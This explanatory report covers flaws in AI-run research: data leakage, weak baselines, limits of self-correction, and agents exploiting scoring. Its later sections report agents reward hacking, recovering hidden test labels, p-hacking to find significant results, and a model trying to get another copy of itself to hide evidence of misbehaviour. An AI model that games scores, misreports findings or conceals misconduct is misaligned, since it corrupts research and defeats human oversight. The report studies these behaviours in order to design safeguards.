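The program can test a suspicious feature by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the scores. In one example from *LeakBench* (2026), a language model wrote code to predict patient outcomes using information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. The code's predictions scored 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it on AUPRC, which reflects how well a model picks out rare cases.

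The choice of metric affects whether anyone notices a leak. In data on 430,731 hospital admissions, leaked features such as length of stay raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. They raised AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by only 0.07. An auditor who looked only at AUROC might dismiss the leak as minor.

Removing a legitimate feature can also cause a large drop in performance if it is a good predictor, so somebody has to find out when the hospital recorded the feature. If another column carries the same information, removing an illegitimate feature may cause only a small drop. The program should therefore also remove related features together.

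Flipping labels to create a known ceiling, as Luo and colleagues did, is another check that a program can run. It exposes only large leaks of the test labels, and one can calculate how large. If the honest score is h, the ceiling is c, and the model has memorised the labels of a share q of the test cases, its score is q + (1 − q)h. This exceeds the ceiling only if

q > (c − h) / (1 − h)

If a model would score 60% without memorising and the ceiling is 80%, it would have to memorise more than half of the test set before the check detected anything. The check also misses features that stand in for the answer, because they predict the original labels and so get the flipped ones wrong.

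To detect leakage across time or between groups, a program can train on earlier cases and test on later ones, or keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split, and compare the score with that of a random split. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) points out that random cross-validation cannot reveal this kind of leakage, because it mixes cases that should be kept apart. Random splitting raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average in datasets that changed over time, while the effect was close to zero in datasets that did not.

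### Errors that agree with each other

Checks that compare files fail when every file contains the same error. Dong built 74 faulty research reports, each with its code, run log and results file. In 49 of them, the files did not match, and a program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49. The program caught none of the other 25, in which Dong had written the same wrong number into the log, the results and the report.

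GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. It usually worked out the answer from the code, in one case calculating that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1,000. Working from the code matters for automated researchers because an agent that invents a result may enter it consistently in every file. Rerunning the program is a more general check, though in Dong's test it missed four faults because the changes fell within the default rounding tolerance.

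On tables of scientific data, a program and a model also caught different faults. A program based on the written description of each column caught 92 of 140 faulty tables without a false alarm. The model caught 65 and raised four false alarms, and together they caught 112. The model was better at noticing values in the wrong unit. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. Dong's tables and programs were small, so these results may not hold for large projects.

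A program is usually a better checker than a language model when someone can state the rule exactly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave a rule-based checker and two language-model judges the same evidence about research claims. The checker reached the right verdict in all 504 cases, and the judges did so in 458 and 385. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid cases.

### Why weak baselines are harder to find

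Code and logs can reveal whether the baseline got fewer resources. The log may record 50 runs of the new method and one of the baseline, or the code may leave every setting of the baseline at its default. An auditor can then run the comparison again:

1. Count the attempts that each method received, and check which data decided the choice between them.
2. Give the baseline the same number of attempts, over settings that suit it, and choose the best on the validation set.
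3. Run both chosen versions several times with new random seeds, on test data that played no part in either choice.
4. Compare the averages, and check whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.

Rerunning a baseline with as many tuning attempts as the new method can reveal that it was badly tuned, but equal numbers of attempts are not always fair, since a method with many settings needs a longer search. The new run may also contain errors. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) mentions a project to reproduce papers from a leading conference. The project's organisers had to withdraw a criticism because their reproduction had compared running times in different units.

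Equal tuning does not help if the baseline is the wrong method. In one of McGreivy and Hakim's comparisons, a neural network beat two iterative solvers but lost to a direct one. A complete log of the original experiment would contain the running times of the network and the iterative solvers, and all of them could be correct. To spot the flaw, an auditor has to know from textbooks, other papers or experience that direct solvers suit this equation.

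A language model may have read some of that literature, and it can search for more. But the best method often depends on details such as the accuracy required. An auditor could propose several methods and run them all, but this takes time and requires a working copy of each.

Nobody has yet measured how well AI systems detect weak baselines when given code and logs. Luo and colleagues' audit covered four other faults, and Yang's detector covered three kinds of leakage, so the improvement from 51.4% to 74.0% does not apply to weak baselines.

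Programs also need outside knowledge, although people can sometimes supply it in advance. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 24 flawed medical prediction models three times each, without access to their code, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A fixed script found all 24 flaws. In eight of the models, the flaw was a reversed effect, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk. The script could recognise these reversals only because its developers had given it a list of established risk factors.

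## Can language models correct their own answers without outside help?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. An automated researcher relies on this whenever it rereads its plan or results without running anything new. In early tests, these revisions usually made answers worse. Training has since made them less harmful, and recent models recover from many mistakes while still working on a problem. However, nearly all the evidence comes from puzzles, maths problems and coding tasks with known answers, whereas the design of a new experiment has no known answer to check against.

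### Why the early successes were misleading

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) retested self-correction on questions where earlier researchers had reported large gains. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, solved 95.5% of 200 school maths problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

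Earlier studies had found the opposite because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The researchers checked each answer against the key, kept it if it was right, and asked the model for another if it was wrong. Under this rule, a model can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so further attempts cannot lower its score. When Huang and colleagues applied the rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

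Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, and the model had at most two rounds of revision. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the remaining options would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That is half of all errors, enough to raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. The stopping rule is also a form of data leakage because it relies on the correct answers, which someone who needs a model's help wouldn't have.

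Huang and colleagues also showed that some studies had compared self-correction with weak baselines. In a writing task with constraints, the prompt for revising described the task more fully than the prompt for the first attempt, and revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered it to 75.1. Another method, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, scored 83.0% on the school maths problems using nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine independent answers, with no criticism, scored 88.2%.

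Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, responded by blaming the wording of the prompts. An instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. In their example, a model correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, then looked for problems and switched to a tropical forest. They recommend neutral wording and turning off the randomness in the model's output. Yet their largest reported gain for GPT-3.5 on the everyday-knowledge questions was from 75.92% to 76.49%, or about seven questions out of 1,221. Better prompts seem to prevent much of the harm but bring little benefit.

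### When revision pays

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose that a = 0.80 and f = 0.25. If b = 0.10, accuracy falls to 0.77, because out of every 100 answers revision spoils eight and repairs only five. If b = 0.02, accuracy rises to 0.834. Revision breaks even when

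b = f(1 − a)/a

which is 6.25% in this example. For a model whose first answers are 95% accurate, the limit is only 1.3%. A better model therefore has to be much more careful about changing its answers, because it has more right ones to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 openly available models corrected their wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. Two results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B, on school maths, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The larger model did this to only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy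 fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

The small model's gain may be another case of a weak baseline. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that Command R7B, a model of similar size, solved 88% of the same problems at the first attempt. The small model's baseline of 17.4% suggests that something was wrong with the prompt or the way Zhang's program read the answers, and a second attempt could fix that without the model understanding the maths any better.

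Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang also trained a small program to predict, from the first answer alone, whether revision would help. For one model on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the program predicted a benefit raised it to 86.0%. In another case, the program missed a gain of almost 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records do not show that the program was always tuned and scored on separate data.

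### Training models to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models directly to revise their answers. Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems on the first attempt and 41.4% after revising. Revising corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and spoiled right answers on 15.8%. In the formula, f (the share of wrong answers corrected) was about 0.10, and b (the share of right answers spoiled) was 0.30.

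Showing the model examples of good revisions did not help much. Some of the trained models learned to give the best first answer they could and then leave it unchanged. One scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Training also used a fixed collection of mistakes, so the model got better at repairing those but worse at repairing the ones it now made itself.

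Kumar and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward for success. Their method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. Reward the model for correct second attempts, while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. This stops it from succeeding merely by answering better the first time.
2. Reward correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for progress from the first to the second.

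After training, revision raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points. Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6 points because they measure from the original model, whose accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it revised. The model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The share of problems where revision made a right answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it made a wrong answer right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

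SCoRe needs an answer key only during training. Competition maths has thousands of problems with known answers. The nearest equivalent for experimental design is a collection such as Tampered ML, whose answer key is less reliable. A model trained on it might also learn to spot inserted flaws without getting better at finding its own, as happened when Kumar and colleagues trained a model on a fixed collection of mistakes.

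*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports that unaided revision helped most consistently on highly verifiable tasks, where a model can easily check its answer. Some stronger models gained little, and some weaker ones could not revise well.

### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that fails to correct an answer may not have found the error, or it may have found it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically. For most of the puzzles, people marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. The best model, GPT-4, found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

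To test whether PaLM 2 could repair wrong answers, Tyen and colleagues told it which step was wrong. It replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle.

Revision could still turn right answers into wrong ones when the model was given the location of a wrong step, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, PaLM 2 corrected 44% of its wrong answers but changed 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

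Newer evidence suggests that models also have trouble fixing their errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of paid online workers the same questions and the same chance to revise. On a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning, the workers' average score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. None of the five models gained more than one percentage point, and Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two GPT-5 models.

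The models detected some of their errors on this test. They revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but frequently replaced one wrong answer with another. When Tao and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right or wrong, the models corrected between 16.8% and 41.3% of the wrong ones. Each question had four options, so picking at random from the other three would correct 33.3%, and only two of the five models did clearly better than that. This feedback helped mainly by stopping the models from changing right answers.

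Telling a model where an error is, or what kind it is, gives it more information than saying only that its answer is wrong. In tests of models that read images as well as text, *MMErroR* (2026) found that marking the faulty step helped modestly and naming the type of error helped more. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar benefit from naming the type of flaw in an experiment.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model that rereads its answer cannot become less uncertain about the solution, because it learns nothing new about the question. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the workers received no new information either and still improved. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice may catch a mistake just by doing more work. Lack of information is a limit only when the question doesn't contain what is needed to answer it. The mathematical questions in this test did contain it,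 but an experimenter often cannot tell from the dataset alone when a hospital recorded a feature.

Models from 2026 are better at locating errors in short solutions, at least when they know an error exists. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the mistakes in solutions with wrong final answers. Another OpenAI model checked 48 of the locations and confirmed 42, or 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 94%. It accepted 33 of the 42 proposed repairs. No person checked these verdicts, and they do not measure how many errors Astra missed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models located their own errors more precisely when they had reasoned in separate steps, although other models again supplied the reference answers.

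Errors are much harder to locate in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six leading models where an agent's run had gone wrong. On software engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the exact step in only 17.9% of cases and Qwen 3.5 in 19.1%, and the proprietary models did about as poorly. The models' guesses were furthest from the actual step on the longest runs. They were far better at telling whether a run contained an error at all. An automated researcher might therefore suspect its result is wrong without knowing which of several hundred steps to change.

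### Do models go easy on their own work?

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models preferred their own text to other models' text. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one available. A cleaner test keeps the work the same and changes only who appears to have produced it.

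Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with errors. If a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct the claim. If the same sentence appears at the start of the model's own reply, the model may simply end the reply there. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning corrected roughly 64.5% fewer errors when the errors appeared to be their own than when a user had made them.

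The blind spot may come from the lack of a cue to check rather than from leniency. A false claim from a user invites a correction, but a model gets no such cue in the middle of its own answer. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct themselves but lacked a prompt to use it. Whose error it is also seems to matter less for real mistakes than for inserted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that they had the knowledge to catch.

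Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contain many examples of authors stopping to correct a mistake. Ordinary training examples are mostly polished answers with no mistakes. Further training on about 5,300 reasoning examples cut one small model's blind spot by 76%.

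Silver and colleagues also found that models can recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. They had a model begin solving a maths problem, and then had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The first model then continued as if it had written everything itself. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, still solved 89.3% of the school maths problems, compared with 96.4% without the inserted errors. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

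The models made these recoveries without being asked to check anything. But Silver and colleagues warn that inserted errors may be unusually easy to notice, because the model would probably not have written them. Some inserted errors also contradict the question. In one case, Llama 3.3 had to calculate overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. The model corrected itself by pointing to the figure in the problem. An agent could catch an experimental flaw in the same way if its code contradicted a written plan, but not if the plan had the same flaw.

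Khullar and colleagues studied finished work, which is closer to self-review. They asked GPT-5 to write patches for faulty software and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, then tested which ones worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it gave the rating straight after writing the patch, and to 0.92 when a user asked for the rating in a follow-up message. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for patches that did not work.

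The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since it implies that GPT-5 could almost always tell a good patch from a bad one without running it, but the drop is more informative than the figure itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches in conversations arranged to look as if Claude had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format of the conversation alone does not explain the drop. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch also made little difference to its rating of the patch's security risk.

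In another of Khullar and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions had led a model to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. Allowing more reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the bias. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. Tsui tested whether a model would fix an inserted error before reaching an answer, while Khullar and colleagues tested how a model judged its own finished work. A reasoning model may be good at catching errors as it works and still rate the finished work too generously.

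### Does this carry over to experiments?

None of these studies had a model revise its own experiment. Unlike a model answering a quiz, an automated researcher can run its code, and a crash or failed test gives it external feedback that it couldn't get by rereading. But data leakage doesn't cause a crash and typically raises the score, so an agent that takes a high score as a sign of quality gets feedback in favour of the flawed experiment.

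A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 experimental designs are sound and 20 have data leakage. As in the earlier example, revision repairs 25% of the flawed designs and introduces leakage into 10% of the sound ones. The outcome depends on which revisions the agent accepts:

| Rule for accepting a revision | Sound designs afterwards |
| --- | --- |
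| Accept none | 80 |
| Accept all | 77 |
| Accept only true repairs, using an answer key | 85 |
| Accept only if the test score rises | 72 |

Under the last rule, the agent rejects all five repairs because removing leakage lowers the score, and keeps all eight new leaks because they raise it. The calculation assumes that leakage always raises the score and that revision changes nothing else. Real cases would be milder, since leakage sometimes makes no difference, but feedback of this kind can still be worse than none. The third rule made the early studies of self-correction look successful, and an agent cannot follow it without an answer key.

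Some checks provide a small part of what an answer key would. For example, an agent can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, which can give evidence of leakage from feature selection that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. The agent can then repair the design and run the check again. Correcting this type of leakage is therefore closer to the verifiable tasks on which revision works best.

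Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer would not give the right one in the first place. One reason is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. The factors of a large number, for example, are hard to find but easy to multiply together. Some experimental flaws are similarly easy to check for. A program can confirm in seconds that two files share no rows, even if the agent that split the data was careless. Weak baselines are harder to catch, because deciding whether a baseline is strong enough takes much the same knowledge as choosing a strong one. An agent that didn't know of a better method when it planned the comparison probably won't think of one when it reviews the plan.

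Asking the model several times has a similar limit. Taking the most common of nine answers worked well on school maths because the model made different mistakes on different attempts. It would not help with a mistake the model makes nearly every time. If most attempts rescale all the data before splitting them, as the LIBSVM guide once advised, the most common answer will have the same flaw.

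## Do agents sometimes exploit a flaw they have noticed?

Some agents do exploit flaws they have noticed. In several experiments from 2026, agents raised their score without doing the work the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Agents have also reported flaws without being asked, and sometimes disclosed the flaw they were exploiting. None of these experiments measured how often agents do either in ordinary research.

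### One inflated score, three explanations

Suppose an agent has to build a classifier, and the test set accidentally contains copies of several hundred training cases. The agent reports 90% accuracy, although its classifier would reach only 75% on new cases. The agent may never have noticed the copies. It may have noticed them, mentioned them in its notes and carried on. Or it may have noticed them and switched to a method that memorises the training cases, because memorising raises its score on the copies. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened, but may be able to tell from the trace log.

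| What happened | Evidence in the trace log | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent did not see the flaw | No mention of the copies, and no check that would have revealed them | A program that searches for duplicates, or a hint to look for them |
| The agent saw the flaw and left it | A note about the copies, but no change to the method or the reported result | A rule that the agent must repair such a flaw and rerun the experiment |
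| The agent saw the flaw and used it | A note about the copies, then a step that makes sense only because of them | Removing the copies, and a final test on data the agent cannot reach |

A list of known flaws helps an agent that overlooked the copies, but it can do harm if the agent is determined to get a high score. Such an agent can use the list to find flaws to exploit.

Agents also don't log everything, so a missing note does not prove that the agent was unaware of the flaw. An agent can benefit from a flaw it never noticed. If it tries ten methods and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to keep the one that memorises. A researcher can test whether the copies influenced the choice by removing them and rerunning the agent many times to see whether it still picks the same method. This test can show influence but not awareness, and a claim of deliberate exploitation needs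 evidence of both. Sometimes the model makes no choice, because the scaffold picks the result by its test score.

### How cheating changed a measurement

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

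The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the gap is so wide, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (the usual rule), 67% if those runs are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so these tasks are beyond the horizon under the usual rule and within it under the other two.

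Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

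METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how much a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, partly because OpenAI did not train the model on the content of its written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If future models seem to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. If they had, trace logs would be much weaker evidence of what an agent had noticed.

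### Exploits that the researchers had not predicted

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find a way to train a language model on the often incorrect labels produced by a smaller one. Agents scored 0 if the larger model did no better than the smaller one, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces. The agents sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

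The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached at most 0.23. The comparison is uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not address the research problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they learned to recognise which language model had written a solution and which models were usually right, and they ran solutions to see whether they worked. They tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. They worked out the correct labels of some test cases from the scores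 the server returned.

Recovering the test labels is hard to explain as an oversight, because it took several deliberate steps that served no other purpose. The shortcut that used the most common answer is more ambiguous. An agent might consider it a legitimate discovery about the data, and a clearer statement of what counts as a solution might be enough to prevent it.

The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits they used their submissions more carefully. The shortcuts in the maths and coding data also worked on a second set of test questions, so an ordinary second test set would not have exposed them. The second maths questions came from a different source, and the second coding questions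 were harder.

But some of the progress was real. The agents' best idea, developed on chat data, also worked on the maths and coding questions. Another idea worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the agents exploited the scoring, or whether the agents mentioned doing so in the findings they shared with one another.

### Agents that disclosed what they were doing

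*Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what agents write about such exploits. In this research system, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 each keep a notebook and have up to about an hour to work on a problem that a program can score. Over fourteen problems, agents exploited lenient scoring in four incidents. In two of these incidents, the agents' notes revealed the exploit before the operator found it in the scores.

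One of these two problems was to build the smallest possible neural network that can add ten-digit numbers. The agents cut the number of adjustable weights from five to one by writing the other four into the program as fixed numbers. When asked to list risks for a reviewer, they said that someone might consider those numbers hidden weights. The other problem was to search for planets in measurements of starlight. The scoring limited the credit for some kinds of finding but not for others. An agent wrote in its notebook that the remaining credit lay in the unlimited kinds, and then submitted 279 doubtful findings of those kinds. In both cases the agents submitted the inflated results despite their disclosures, but the disclosures gave the operator an easy way to catch them.

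The other two incidents are harder to classify. In one, a faulty formula for partial credit gave 0.81 to a failed attempt at a quantum error-correcting code and 0.80 to a code that worked, and an agent submitted the failed attempt. In the other, agents in an earlier planet search reported drops in starlight of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet cannot block more than 100% of a star's light. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan cites no note in which the agents acknowledged either problem. The agents may have exploited the scoring knowingly, or they may have pursued a higher score without noticing the flaw.

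The exploits inflated the apparent rate of progress. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but in 8 of those 39, some or all of the gain came from scoring that the operator later corrected.

The same system provides the best evidence of honest conduct. Two agents reported that the checking program they had been given was unfinished and crashed. A third noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical, and a fourth found that one of the operator's formulas broke down at a point in the best known solution. Nobody had asked them to look for such errors. However, the errors either got in the agents' way or offered no obvious route to a higher score, so the agents gave up nothing by reporting them.

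A few agents showed restraint even when it meant giving up a potential gain. One agent designing a computer chip declined to submit a lower-energy version because it met a timing requirement by only 0.2 picoseconds. Another declined to claim a possible planet because the observations covered too short a period. A different agent did claim the same signal, which later passed several more tests, although nobody has confirmed that it is a planet.

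An agent with good intentions can still leave a flaw uncorrected because it doesn't notice it. In one run, an agent had to write its own scoring program for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for this size is 180. The agent reversed the scale by mistake, so better networks scored lower. The record scored 0.45 instead of 0.55, and a network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.36. Another agent audited the program and described the intended scale without realising that the program did the opposite. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the two figures for the record disagreed, but simply used the program's figure. The agents found no better network, so the error did not affect the conclusion.

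Santhanalakshmi Ganesan did not systematically search the logs for exploitation, and one person operated the system. The four incidents are therefore a minimum count for this project and provide little evidence of how often other agents behave this way.

### Searching for a significant result

In statistical work, the tempting number is often a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting one with a p-value below that threshold, which is post-hoc selection based on p-values instead of test scores.

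In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether agents do this under mild pressure. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings or health, after either 6 or 12 months. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the statistical model. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 usable trials. In the same kind of test, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

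With k independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and the probability that at least one is significant by chance is 60%, or less if the outcomes are correlated. Choosing the best outcome could therefore account for Claude Opus 5.5's rate but not GPT-6-Luna's 98%. Reaching 98% would take the equivalent of about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied the participants or the statistical model.

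The agents were not necessarily being deceptive. Their instructions invited them to explore the data and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, which was meant only to motivate a further study. Some agents even tried to correct the flaw by adjusting their p-values for the number of analyses. This was only a partial correction, because the set of analyses they adjusted for also depended on the data.

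An agent's stated reasons can also be misleading. In another test, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on whether immigration reduces support for welfare. It tried the same analysis on six outcomes and described this in its log as a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results. It then chose the outcome with what it called "the clearest negative estimate". Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agent again on 500 subsets of the data in which its chosen analysis looked at least as significant as before, and on 500 in which it looked less significant. The agent chose that analysis 79 times in the first group and 32 times in the second, so the results influenced its choice. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. Selection had therefore exaggerated the evidence, but the finding was still significant.

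Agents respond differently to different kinds of pressure. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) in which agents analysed the immigration data while playing people with strong political views. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often complied, finding significant negative effects in 13 of 18 runs as an opponent of immigration and significant positive effects in 9 of 19 runs as a supporter. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna never produced a significant result that matched the assigned view. Yet when asked for something compelling, GPT-6-Luna found an effect in 97 of 99 trials where none existed.

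### Does training on scores encourage exploitation?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is a score that the model can inflate, training strengthens exploitation along with honest success. Suppose that a share s of the model's attempts exploit a flaw and always succeed, while honest attempts succeed with probability h. The share of rewarded attempts that exploit the flaw is

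s / (s + (1 − s)h)

If a model exploits a flaw in 5% of its attempts (s), every exploit is rewarded, and 20% of its honest attempts succeed (h), then exploits make up 21% of the rewarded attempts. If the model then behaves as those attempts did, the share rises to 57% in the next round and 87% in the one after. Real training changes a model more gradually, and developers try to detect and penalise exploits. The formula also implies that reward favours exploits most on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed, and would not favour them at all if honest attempts always succeeded.

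The direct evidence for this effect is second-hand. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Research*, a blog post hostile to the work it describes, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks with deliberate loopholes, and by the end of training the model exploited them 40% of the time. The post also says the model had begun to reason about what the checker would read instead of what the task required, but behaved well where it detected no scorer. Even if the account is accurate, the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often models exploit loopholes in ordinary training, because every task here had one.

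The other experiments do not isolate the effect of training, because the tasks created pressure. Wen and colleagues' agents were trying to raise a score, and GPT-6-Luna was asked for a compelling finding. The same model might behave differently on another task.

When agents report problems unasked, that is evidence that training on scores does not always make a model secretive. But an agent that reports a flaw may still exploit it, as the agents in the addition task did. Their score did not penalise them for mentioning the fixed numbers. If developers deducted points whenever an agent admitted to an exploit, the agent could avoid the penalty either by giving up the exploit or by no longer mentioning it.

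## Which safeguards make automated experiments more reliable?

The safeguard with the best experimental support is to prevent the agent from scoring its own work. Meta's research agent AIRA2 did much worse in machine-learning competitions when it did its own scoring. Researchers have tested most other safeguards on only a few tasks, or only in combination, and none of them reliably exposes a weak baseline.

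### Repairing leaks before the program runs

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe a Google agent that writes programs for machine-learning competitions. Its language model sometimes wrote leaky code, so they added a checker that examines every program before it runs:

1. Extract the part of the program that prepares the data.
2. Ask a language model whether that part leaks information.
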